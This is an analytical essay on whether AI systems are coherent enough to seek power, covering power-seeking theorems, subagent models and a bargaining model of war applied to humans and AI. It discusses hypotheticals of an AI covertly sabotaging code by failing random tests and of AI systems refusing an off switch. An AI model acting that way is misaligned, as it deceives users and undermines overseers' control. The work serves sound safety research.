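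An AI system with a consistent aim can also score as highly incoherent on this measure. For example, a system might sabotage every program it writes by making it fail one of its ten tests, chosen at random so that nobody notices a pattern. Each test would then pass 90 per cent of the time. Under the paper's scoring method for software repairs, the system's error would be 0.10, made up of a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence would be 0.9.

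Of the four components of unity, error-incoherence comes closest to measuring stable aims, but only across repeated attempts at one task. It is better evidence of whether a user can rely on getting the same result twice than of whether the model has a goal.

### A survey of animals, organizations and AI models

In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He tested the idea with a small survey, which he, Hägele and their colleagues report alongside their experiments. The survey is the only dataset among these studies that covers both human organizations and AI models.

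Four people listed a total of 60 animals and other organisms, well-known people, human organizations and AI models. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence without being told the hypothesis. Within each of the four groups, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

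The survey had only 14 participants across all roles, all of them acquaintances of Sohl-Dickstein with a background in neuroscience or machine learning, and he treats it as a pilot. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question in different ways.

The survey question combined three criteria: how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A large charity that runs schools and clinics may seem less devoted to one fixed goal than a sea anemone does, even if its departments cooperate perfectly. The survey cannot distinguish this charity from one whose departments spend their time blocking each other, yet only the second charity lacks unity in the sense that matters for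 Allison's bureaucracies or Schweller's fragmented states.

Raters may also have mistaken plans they did not understand for a lack of plans. Soviet conduct in Cuba would have puzzled an outsider whether it followed from a subtle strategy or from crews obeying their usual routines. The survey is therefore evidence that some well-informed people do not associate intelligence with single-mindedness, but it offers little support for a general law covering both governments and machines.

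### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers used one word for several properties. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same forecasts nearly every time, so its answers had little of the variance that Hägele and colleagues measured, but a trader could still have made a sure profit from them. Conversely, a model's forecasts can vary between attempts and still be coherent on average. This happens if it puts the chance of heads at 0.4 on half its attempts and 0.6 on the other half, and does the same for tails, because both forecasts then average 0.5.

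Mazeika and colleagues studied the same property as Ajayi and colleagues, consistent preferences, and the two studies used many of the same outcomes. Their results are compatible if a model can rank a fixed list consistently but does so less consistently when the items are altered slightly. Their disagreement about scale is harder to resolve. Ajayi and colleagues have good evidence that a larger model need not be more coherent, but three sizes of GPT-5.4 are too few to show that scale has no general effect.

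The findings on reasoning conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, and most did better with it on. Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning in models that were already using it. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. Reasoning may well help on average, even if an unusually long attempt is a sign that the model is struggling.

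None of these studies followed a model through months of work to see whether it kept the same aim, so they provide little evidence about the component of unity that both predictions of conflict rely on most. They suggest that a model can be consistent on some comparisons and erratic on others. Every model in the investment study favoured more return with less risk, even those that could not treat two identical portfolios alike. The argument that an agent with goals will seek resources depends on this kind of consistency, but these models were choosing portfolios because a user had asked them to, which is very different from seeking money for their own purposes.

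Most of the figures describe models that their developers have since replaced. The survey's raters judged AI models of early 2023, and the experiments on error-incoherence used Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The ladder test used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which also have successors. The investment study ran in June 2026 but included GPT-4o, from 2024, and excluded models that reason before they answer. Andrews and Sarkar tested the newest group, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found sure losses there too, but their experiments with irrelevant remarks used only GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025. Nobody has yet shown whether such remarks would sway a newer model's forecasts as much.

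## Power-seeking without a utility maximizer

An argument that holds only for perfect expected utility maximizers may not apply to language models, whose choices are only partly consistent. Mathematical work on power-seeking began with perfect maximizers, but later results also cover agents that choose carelessly, inconsistently or at random.

### Optimal policies and open options

Alex Turner and his colleagues tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), a year before Turner helped develop shard theory. They modelled an agent that moves among a finite number of states and earns a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. They defined a state's power, roughly, as the most an agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

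Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left leads to one final outcome, A. Going right leads to a second fork, where the agent can choose B, C or D. If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, A is worth 0.5 on average and the best of B, C and D is worth 0.75. The agent has more power if it goes right because it still has a choice there.

There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes, and A has the highest value in 6 of them. An agent that always obtains the best outcome therefore goes left in 6 cases and right in the other 18, or three-quarters of the time.

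Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Their theorem applies when the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, as the set B, C and D includes a copy of A. In that case, at least as many ways of redistributing a set of rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Such models usually represent being switched off as a single state that the agent never leaves, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

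In Thorstad's statement of the theorem, each action must also lead to states the agent cannot reach any other way. If the agent could visit A and then return to the fork, going left first would not rule anything out, so the theorem would not apply.

### Retargetability

No real system finds the best possible policy in a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable if changing one of its parameters, such as its goal, redirects it to different outcomes.

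For a more exact definition, let θ be the list of values that the rule works from, and let φ be a way of rearranging any such list. A rule is retargetable from the left outcome to the right ones if some φ has the following property for every θ:

if θ makes the rule more likely to end up on the left, φ(θ) makes it more likely to end up on the right.

Every list that favours the left then has a partner that favours the right, so at least as many lists favour the right as the left. If n different rearrangements each turn every left-favouring list into a right-favouring one, and never produce the same list twice, at least n times as many lists favour the right as the left. In the example n is 3, because we can swap A's value with that of B, C or D. Each of the 6 lists that send a maximizer left yields three that send it right, which accounts for all 18.

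Turner and Tadepalli proved that this kind of tendency holds for any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. They list several such rules:

- A maximizer picks the most valuable outcome, and a minimizer picks the least valuable.
- A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough.
- A noisy chooser, which they call Boltzmann-rational, usually picks valuable outcomes but sometimes picks poor ones.
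- Another rule draws a few outcomes at random and takes the best of them.
- A quantilizer picks at random from the top part of the range, such as the best 10 per cent.

A random chooser, which gives every final outcome the same chance, also meets the condition. The table below gives each agent's probability of going left at the fork. The satisficer accepts any outcome worth 3 or more, and the noisy chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to its value.

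| Value of A | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer | Noisy chooser | Random chooser | "Always go left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 64% | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 24% | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 25% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 25% | 100% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

The first five rules have the same average because they distinguish the four outcomes only by their values. Over all 24 lists, each rule picks each outcome a quarter of the time, and three of the four outcomes are on the right. Turner and Tadepalli give a smaller example from the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost kills the player on the left and the player can reach a cherry or an apple on the right. In this example, each of the five rules picks left a third of the time on average.

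The result therefore doesn't depend on consistent preferences. The noisy chooser may choose differently each time it faces the same options, and the random chooser has no preferences at all. But each selects a final outcome and then reaches it, which requires the other three components of unity to some degree. The agent has to settle on one outcome, find a route to it, and keep to its choice from the first fork to the second.

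An agent that tossed a coin at each fork would go right only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli liken this to turning a steering wheel at random rather than driving to a random destination. They also discuss the opening of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible moves. If every move except climbing down a ladder is fatal, a player who picks moves at random dies four times in five. But a player who picks a final scene at random will usually climb down, because most of the possible scenes lie beyond the ladder.

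The random chooser also shows that "seeking" power can be a misleading description. It goes right because more outcomes are there, and it would have no reason to resist if someone closed the roads to C and D. A maximizer would resist whenever C or D was its favourite outcome, and people worry about advanced AI because of this resistance.

### Habits and the training that produces them

The rule "always go left" is not retargetable, because changing the values of the outcomes does not change the choice it produces. A network follows such a rule if seeing a fork triggers a left turn whatever lies beyond. A network with many such rules might turn left at one fork and right at another, but the number of outcomes each turn kept open would not influence its choice. To predict whether the network would gather resources or avoid being switched off, a forecaster would have to find out which rules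 it had.

Real networks can fall between these extremes. Mini and colleagues could often send their maze network to a square they chose by changing one internal value, so it was partly retargetable within a maze. That does not mean it chose among longer-term outcomes, such as staying in the maze or being switched off.

A training process can also be retargetable when the network it produces is not. Suppose developers reward one of the four outcomes, and training gives the network a fixed habit that leads to it. A network trained to reach A will always go left at the first fork, and one trained to reach B, C or D will always go right. If developers were equally likely to reward any of the four, three in four networks would go right, even though none of them chose among outcomes.

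Even if a critic shows that a network consists of habits, the network may therefore still have habits of acquiring resources. Such habits are less robust than a plan, however. If someone blocked the road on the right, a planner would look for another route, but a network with only the habit of turning right might keep walking into the barrier.

Changing the rewards can redirect an agent only if its training is good enough to discover the rewarded behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards could not have sent it elsewhere. An algorithm that explored further might stay in the room for a key under one set of rewards, but leave to find a sword if developers exchanged the reward for the key with the reward for the sword.

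Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. The first part is plausible, because developers want methods that can teach many different tasks. The second also depends on which tasks developers choose. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results are not concerning if the system shares human interests, and less concerning if it is retargetable only over immediate actions.

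### What the counts leave unproved

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that predictions of catastrophe need a much stronger claim than that agents keep their options open. This claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain goals so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but their theorem concerns keeping options open, and Thorstad finds no extended argument that connects the theorem to the conjecture.

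Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point by comparing AI systems with states. A state that seeks power need not obliterate all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier theorem in 2015 that does concern resources. Their model divides a universe into regions and lets a utility maximizer move resources between them. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1 to the region where people live and 3 to another region, and can destroy one useful unit in the human region to create one in the other. With each transfer it loses 1 unit of utility and gains 3, so it strips the human region of resources. Thorstad replies that the weights presumably come from the designers. If they gave the human region a weight of 5, the same agent would move resources into it.

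He raises a different problem with the shutdown results by imagining that designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the four-outcome example, replacing A with nine dreams would put nine of the twelve outcomes on the left, so a maximizer would go left three times in four.

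Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible replies. They could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then designers would have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would regard all the dreams as much the same, but then we can no longer predict what it will do by counting outcomes. The second reply is more believable. It means a forecaster needs to know which differences between outcomes matter to the agent, and this depends on its training.

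Thorstad's most important objection is to the step from counting lists of values to predicting behaviour. He considers a choice between helping an old woman across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of ways to rearrange the values that favour crime, without making him much more likely to commit a crime.

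Likewise, "three times in four" in the fork example is a share of the possible lists, and is a probability only if every list is equally likely. If training made A the best outcome in 90 per cent of systems, 90 per cent of maximizers would go left.

Thorstad is less convincing about how reliably training gives systems the right values. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognize the plan as wrong, but a model's prediction about its own conduct is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the power.

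### When a maximizer with unknown goals wants power

Even if an AI system does maximize expected utility, it may not seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that Sia, his agent with randomly selected desires, is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and allow more choices later. The last of these biases agrees with the result at the fork. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

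Acquiring resources often requires giving something up. Gallow observes that if Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. Having more options can also be a disadvantage, since choosing among them takes longer and other agents may resent her for having them.

Some philosophers doubt even the results that favour convergence. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument for convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support dangerous convergence.

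Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He considers a "random agent", an expected utility maximizer about whose values we know almost nothing, so that any list of values is as likely as any rearrangement of it. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about, and distinguishes four ways in which one position can offer a wider range than another:

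| Sense of power | X gives more power than Y if | Chance that the random agent chooses X |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | More than half |
| Interiority | X extends the range that Y offers in every direction | Almost certain |
| Permuted inclusion | X would include everything in Y, and more, if we relabelled the outcomes | At least half |
| Permuted interiority | X would extend Y's range in every direction if we relabelled the outcomes | More than half |

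Money might increase an agent's power in the second sense if it improved the agent's chances of achieving any goal it might have. An agent would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to gain such power. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so one option rarely offers everything another does.

Tarsney thinks that survival usually gives an agent more power, because an agent that survives could bring about the same lottery as one that is destroyed by doing nothing. He admits that this is somewhat idealized, which may explain part of his disagreement with Gallow. Suppose engineers would keep watching an idle AI system but would move on to other work if it were gone. The system could not get them to move on by doing nothing. Survival and destruction would then each offer something that the other did not, and the system's choice would depend on its values.

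Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will choose. With four outcomes, compare the following options:

- Rule out one outcome of your choice, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others.
- Raise the chance of one outcome to one-half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the others.

An agent that values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second, so it will choose the first and rule out the bad outcome. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 gets 1/3 from the first option and 1/2 from the second, so it will choose the second and raise the chance of the outcome it wants. Which option gives more power therefore depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

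The difficulty largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any maximizer would want this power unless it already expected to do well or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. Tarsney expects the prediction to be less useful in a world with many strong actors, where pursuing power is risky and no one can hope to control everything. He adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's, although it usually will if they want different things and neither will give way.

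These results assume expected utility maximization and would be weaker for less coherent agents. A noisy agent that often picked options it valued less might turn down even near-absolute power. Thorstad's 2026 paper does not discuss Tarsney's results, but its objection to counting rearrangements also applies to them, because the random agent could have any values. Tarsney accepts that he has not shown that real AI systems' goals will be anything like random.

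### Committees of subagents

Besides averaging over possible goals, one can do without a maximizer by supposing that an agent contains several subagents, each with its own consistent goals. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed treating some agents as committees in which every member has a utility function and a veto. The committee accepts a change only if at least one member gains and no member loses.

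The woman who could not choose between a job abroad and a job near her parents might contain such a committee. One member cares most about her career and prefers the foreign job at either salary. The other cares most about her parents and prefers the job near home. Both prefer the foreign job with the $500 raise to the same job without it. The committee therefore prefers the higher salary abroad but has no preference between the foreign job and the one near home, so its preferences are incomplete in the way Thornley described.

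The committee also avoids the money pump, because the career member vetoes the first trade, from the better-paid foreign job to the job near home. More generally, no series of trades can bring the committee back to its original option with less money, because every trade it accepts makes some member better off and none worse off. The drawback is that its final option depends on the one it started with.

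Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that members of such a committee would often do better by giving up their vetoes. Suppose the committee is about to receive one of two offers, each equally likely:

| Offer | Gain to first member | Gain to second member |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | 10 |

Suppose a committee of two will receive one of two equally likely offers. Each offer would give one member 10 units of utility and take 1 from the other, and each member gains from a different offer. If both members keep their vetoes, the committee rejects whichever offer comes, and nobody gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. If they made such agreements about all their future choices, the committee would become an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Arrow's theorem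 does not prevent this, because the members only need to combine their own preferences, including how strong these are, and not to find a rule that works for every possible set of rankings.

The members must agree before they know which offer they will get, since a member who knew it would lose 1 would have no reason to sign. They must also estimate the odds similarly. If the second member thought the first offer was 95 per cent likely, its expected gain would be 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45, and it would refuse. Something must also stop a member from vetoing the unwelcome offer when it arrives. Logrolling coalitions in governments make comparable deals, though these may leave out the public who pay for them. Nobody has shown that the circuits of a neural network can make or enforce contracts.

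An agent's members may agree to gather resources even when their aims differ. Suppose an AI system with two members can acquire a pool of computing power. The pool is worth 10 to whichever member controls it and is a loss of 4 to the other, because their projects conflict. If each has an even chance of control, both expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 and approve. If one member thinks it has only a one-in-five chance of control, it expects 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2 and vetoes the acquisition. Resources that are useful for almost any purpose are also useful to a rival member, so disagreement inside an agent can leave the argument for convergence intact or defeat it.

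Whether the committee survives depends a lot on what happens if it does nothing. If its operators can switch the system off unless it resists, one member that accepts being switched off can veto any resistance. But if they need the committee's consent, one member that wants to keep running can refuse it. The same members with the same aims could therefore make the system easy or hard to switch off.

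### Influence without coherence

According to Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory, more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, so very capable AI systems may not pursue any goal consistently enough to be dangerous. Some critics reply that a system's influence over the world matters more than its coherence. People have many conflicting motives, yet they have changed their surroundings more than any other animal has. Roads and helicopters would hardly exist if nobody had tried to build them. A ball rolling downhill fits a simple utility function very well, since it behaves as if it were minimizing its potential energy, but that doesn't make it dangerous.

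The reply is right that incoherence doesn't guarantee safety. The noisy chooser in the table contradicts itself from one attempt to the next and still tends to keep its options open. But influence on the scale of a road network usually requires more unity than the reply suggests. A government that builds a motorway has to choose a route and keep to it for years, through changes of staff and sometimes of ruling party, although its other preferences can remain inconsistent.

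The same critics expect a sufficiently capable system to stop making mistakes that people could exploit, such as overlooking that its programmers could switch it off before it achieved anything. This is plausible if the system is trying to achieve something. But a very capable system that is just a collection of habits might describe its off switch perfectly when asked and still have no habit of protecting it.

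## Bargaining and war when the parties are divided

An actor that wants more power does not have to fight for it. War destroys things that both sides value, so two rivals who know roughly how a war would end could both do better by agreeing on a similar division in advance. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to reach such agreements.

Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor. He says in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject, but too cumbersome. He leaves out leaders who gain from a war while their people bear the losses, though he thinks such cases are very important in practice.

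### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a pot worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes the whole pot, and fighting costs each side 0.1. War is then worth the same to both:

0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4

A and B each prefer any share above 0.4 to war, so both would rather accept a split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 than fight. The width of this bargaining range, 0.2, equals the total cost of the war. If A's chance of winning rose to 80 per cent, the range would move to between 0.7 and 0.9 but would be just as wide. The balance of power therefore affects which settlements both sides would accept, but doesn't explain why they fight.

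This is a problem for structural realists such as Waltz, who argued that wars occur because nothing prevents them. Fearon replies that anarchy explains why a state is free to attack, but not why two states would both pass up a deal that each prefers to war. He likewise argues that a spiral of mutual fear may well produce an arms race but does not by itself explain a war.

The model assumes that each side has some true probability of winning a war, that neither side likes to gamble, and that the sides can divide whatever they are disputing. The last assumption seems to fail for the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. In principle the candidates could have taken turns. Fearon thinks nobody proposed this because domestic politics would have made alternating kings unworkable, not because the throne was inherently indivisible.

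### Private information and commitment problems

Fearon concludes that rational, unitary states fight for two main reasons, one of which is that a state may have private information about its strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it.

Suppose A's cost of war is either 0.1 or 0.4, and only A knows which. War is worth 0.4 to a resolute A and 0.1 to a reluctant one. B thinks the two are equally likely and can make one final offer. If B offers 0.4, A will accept either way and B will keep 0.6. If B offers 0.1, a reluctant A will accept and leave B with 0.9, but a resolute A will fight, and war is worth 0.4 to B. The low offer gives B 0.65 on average, so B makes it, and there is an even chance of war. B can't rely on A's word that it is resolute, because a reluctant A would say the same.

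A mediator could prevent this war by proposing an equal split, which even a resolute A would accept. But *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of formal models, explains that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if the private information concerns military strength. A strong state will settle only for a large share, and a weak state will pretend to be strong unless asking for a large share risks war.

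The other reason is a commitment problem, which arises when both sides prefer a deal to war but at least one of them would later have an incentive to break it. Suppose A and B must divide a pot of 1 in each of three years, and the winner of a war takes all the remaining pots. B has a 50 per cent chance of winning this year but only a 10 per cent chance from next year on. If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.4. An equal split every year would give each side 1.5, so both would prefer that to fighting now.

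However, A will have no reason to keep to equal shares once it is stronger. War over the last two pots would be worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to B and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 to A, so A would never leave B more than the remaining 0.3. Even if A gave B the whole of this year's pot, B could count on at most 1.3 in total, so B attacks now. Fearon thinks that this inability to make a binding promise causes preventive wars, and that a shift in power alone would not be enough.

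Disunity can make both problems worse. A government that may lose the next election cannot promise much on behalf of its successor, and one that does not control its own forces may be unable to keep a promise even while in office. In the 1750s Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts to claim the Ohio River Valley. According to the historian Patrice Higonnet, whom Baliga and Sjöström cite, neither government wanted a war, but local commanders acted in ways that neither had foreseen. British and French forces clashed, and neither side found it possible to back down.

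### When one faction decides

Disunity can also cause a war even when everyone knows the odds and keeps their promises. In a variant of the earlier example, the pot is still 1, the odds are even and war costs each side 0.1, but a single faction decides whether A fights. The faction takes 60 per cent of anything A wins in war but only 30 per cent of a settlement, and it bears 10 per cent of A's costs. It might consist of generals who would govern a conquered province but get little from a trade treaty.

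| | Value of war | Value of an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Faction | 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.29 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Rest of A | 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.11 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| A as a whole | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The faction prefers war to an equal split. It would accept a settlement only if its 30 per cent of A's share came to at least 0.29, so A would need about 0.97 of the pot. That would leave B with about 0.03, and B would rather fight because war is worth 0.4 to it. There is therefore no bargaining range, although A as a whole would gain from peace.

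In the example, the bargaining range disappears because the faction's share of conquests is twice its share of settlements. Its small share of the costs matters less. If the faction took 60 per cent of any settlement, as it does of conquests, it would accept any share for A above about 0.48, and B would agree to 0.5. Fearon similarly finds that leaders who bear none of the costs of a war would still prefer some settlements to fighting, provided both sides dislike risk.

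After an equal split, the rest of A could try to win the faction's consent by giving it another 0.15, which would leave the faction with 0.30 and the others with 0.20. Both groups would then be better off than in a war. But the faction may suspect that the transfers will stop once the army has gone home. This commitment problem inside A resembles the difficulty that committees of subagents have in enforcing their contracts. In this example, disunity therefore leads to war only if A's groups cannot make and keep a bargain.

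### Political bias

In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Jackson and Morelli built a general model of leaders whose interests differ from their country's. They define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the spoils of war divided by the leader's share of the wealth at risk. A leader who would receive 30 per cent of the spoils but owns 10 per cent of the country's wealth has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 is considered unbiased and weighs gains and losses as the country as a whole would.

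In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each of them 10, and the loser also hands 40 to the winner. On average, a country that fights gains 20 in spoils and loses 30, so an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid war. A leader with a bias of 3 counts the 20 as 60, which is more than the 30 lost, and so wants to fight.

| Biases of the two leaders | Result |
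|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Peace without payment |
| 3 and 1 | The country with the unbiased leader pays 10, and there is peace |
| 3 and 3 | War |

The payment of 10 is just enough to prevent war, because a leader with a bias of 3 counts it as 30, the same as that leader's expected gain from war. A leader with a bias of 4 would demand 12.5, more than the other country would pay, so a single biased leader can be enough to cause a war.

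Two unbiased leaders can always find a peaceful deal if they can make payments and keep promises. Jackson and Morelli suggest that this may explain why democracies rarely fight one another, assuming democratic leaders tend to be less biased. They stress that the explanation depends on the leaders' lack of bias, so two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could still go to war.

In the model, citizens may also want a leader who doesn't share their interests. In the example, a country can gain 10 by replacing an unbiased leader with one whose bias is 3, as long as the other country does not do the same. If both do it, they fight. When citizens choose leaders without knowing how much will be at stake, they may accept some risk of war for a stronger bargaining position. An electorate with one consistent aim could therefore deliberately create a division between itself and its leader.

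Leaders in this model get the same share of a payment as they do of the spoils of war, so a payment can satisfy them unless they are very biased. The faction in the earlier example is harder to buy off because most of any settlement goes to other people.

### A test of unitary and domestic models

These examples show that domestic interests could cause wars, but not that they do. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's *War and Reason* (1992) compares two versions of a game in which a pair of states can keep the status quo, negotiate, give in or fight. In one version, leaders respond only to pressures from the international system. In the other, they also respond to domestic politics. The domestic version was more consistent with the historical record in a test on 707 dyad-years (a dyad-year is one pair of states in one year) from Europe between 1816 and 1970.

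Bruce Russett was not fully persuaded by the book. In his review, *Processes of Dyadic Choice for War and Peace* (1995), he calls both versions highly stylized and says realists might reject the one attributed to them, although they would then need to supply a better one. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman could not observe how much each state valued each outcome, so they estimated it partly from how similar the states' alliances were, a measure they admitted was crude. They also assumed that using force does a leader more political harm at home when victory is more likely, because people dislike bullying the weak. Russett thinks they did not defend this assumption well.

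Later tests gave mixed results. Bennett and Stam (2000), in *A Cross-Validation of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's International Interaction Game*, extended the data to the whole world from 1816 to 1984. The theory did well for "politically relevant" pairs of states (usually neighbours and pairs that include a major power), but the relationship was less clear among all pairs.

A later book by Bennett and Stam broke the results down by region, according to a political scientist's post on the blog Duck of Minerva. The model predicted conflict reasonably well in Europe. In the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, conflict was less common when the model predicted war than when it did not. Bennett and Stam suggested that the model assumes Western preferences.

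The post offers a different explanation. Leaders in those two regions have faced a much greater danger of civil war than of war with another state, and the model leaves civil war out. Even in the domestic version, each state is a single player. A democratic leader values some outcomes differently from an autocrat, but nobody else in the state makes a decision. The comparison is therefore evidence that domestic politics affects what states want, but it doesn't test what happens when several groups inside a state can act for themselves.

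### How division can prevent war

Suppose A can go to war only if the faction and the rest of A both agree. War is worth 0.11 to the rest of A, who receive 70 per cent of any settlement, so they will veto war whenever A's share is above about 0.16. The veto makes peace much more likely, but it also weakens A's threats. B could offer 0.2 without risking an attack, whereas a unified A would have fought if offered less than 0.4. If the rule instead required both groups to approve a settlement, the faction could block peace by itself.

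*Are Some Democracies More Dangerous Than Others?* (2004), a dissertation on 29 democracies after the Second World War, finds that groups with a veto do not always constrain the use of force. One reason, suggested by Snyder's account of coalitions, may be that a group accepts another group's war in return for support for its own project.

Open disagreement can also reduce the problem of private information. In the earlier example, B risked war because it could not tell whether A was resolute. Suppose A's parliament debates the matter in public and B learns the truth from the debate. B will offer 0.4 if A is resolute and 0.1 if it is reluctant, and A will accept in both cases. An opposition party's support for a threat is especially informative if the party would normally gain by embarrassing the government. But the signal is imperfect, because a party may back a threat out of patriotism or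 oppose it to win votes. A foreign government might also mistake a noisy debate for unwillingness to fight.

Having to answer to the public can also make a leader's promise or threat more believable. Baliga and Sjöström report Fearon's 1994 argument that democratic leaders can commit themselves more easily because voters would punish them for backing down. The same pressure can make a crisis more dangerous, since a leader who has made a public threat finds it harder to withdraw.

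How aggressive a leader is depends a lot on who can remove them and what those people want. In the model in *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict* (Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström, 2011), leaders may lose power if they fail to stand up to a foreign threat. An autocrat who depends on hawkish supporters may then be more aggressive than either a democratic leader or a dictator who is sure of staying in office. In the model, giving more people a say over the leader therefore does not steadily reduce the risk of war, and Baliga and colleagues found some evidence for this in the historical data.

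### Goldstein's model of war between humans and AI

Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals are incompatible with ours. He expects both of Fearon's problems to be unusually severe. People and AI systems have never fought a war, so neither side could judge its chances from past wars. Scores on AI ability tests don't translate into a probability of victory. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be obedient and see no reason to bargain with them.

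The commitment problem arises because AI systems keep improving, sometimes in sudden jumps. Like B in the three-year example, humanity would be tempted to fight while it still had a good chance of winning. Some compromises would also change the balance of power. For example, AI systems that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, so they might refuse one even in exchange for something valuable.

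Goldstein leaves out competition between interest groups inside each party, partly because nobody can predict the motives of particular leaders or groups in a future war. He also thinks the structure of the agents will matter less than the structure of the game. The faction example counts against this as a general claim. The pot, the odds and the costs to each side are the same whether or not A is divided, but the parties have a range of possible settlements only when A is unified.

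He could correctly reply that the faction and its shares are part of the game, but a forecaster would then have to know how the AI side was organized before defining the game.

Goldstein calls his analysis a "worst-case scenario" because he shows that war could break out even if both sides played their best strategies. The label fits the assumption that the parties are rational, but not the assumption that they are unified. In the faction example, every group acts rationally and war happens only because A is divided, so someone who assumes unity may underestimate the risk of war.

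How much internal division matters depends on the makeup of the AI side. A single agent with one consistent set of aims has no factions, and neither does a group of copies that all want the same state of the world. A union of AI systems with different aims could have factions, some of which might gain more from a war than from a settlement. Goldstein's claim is most plausible for dangers that affect every member of a party in the same way, such as an enemy whose strength nobody can measure.

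Humanity is also divided among many governments and companies, some of which might profit from a conflict that was disastrous for everyone else. One government's promise not to build a more powerful AI system would not bind the others. AI systems could therefore have reason to distrust a human offer even if everyone who made it was sincere.

An earlier comment on LessWrong raised the same difficulty about war between superintelligences. The commenter pointed out that Fearon assumes unitary states, but the part of a state that chooses war may take most of the benefits and leave most of the losses to others. The commenter saw no reason why superintelligences would have to be unitary, and thought something similar could happen with them.

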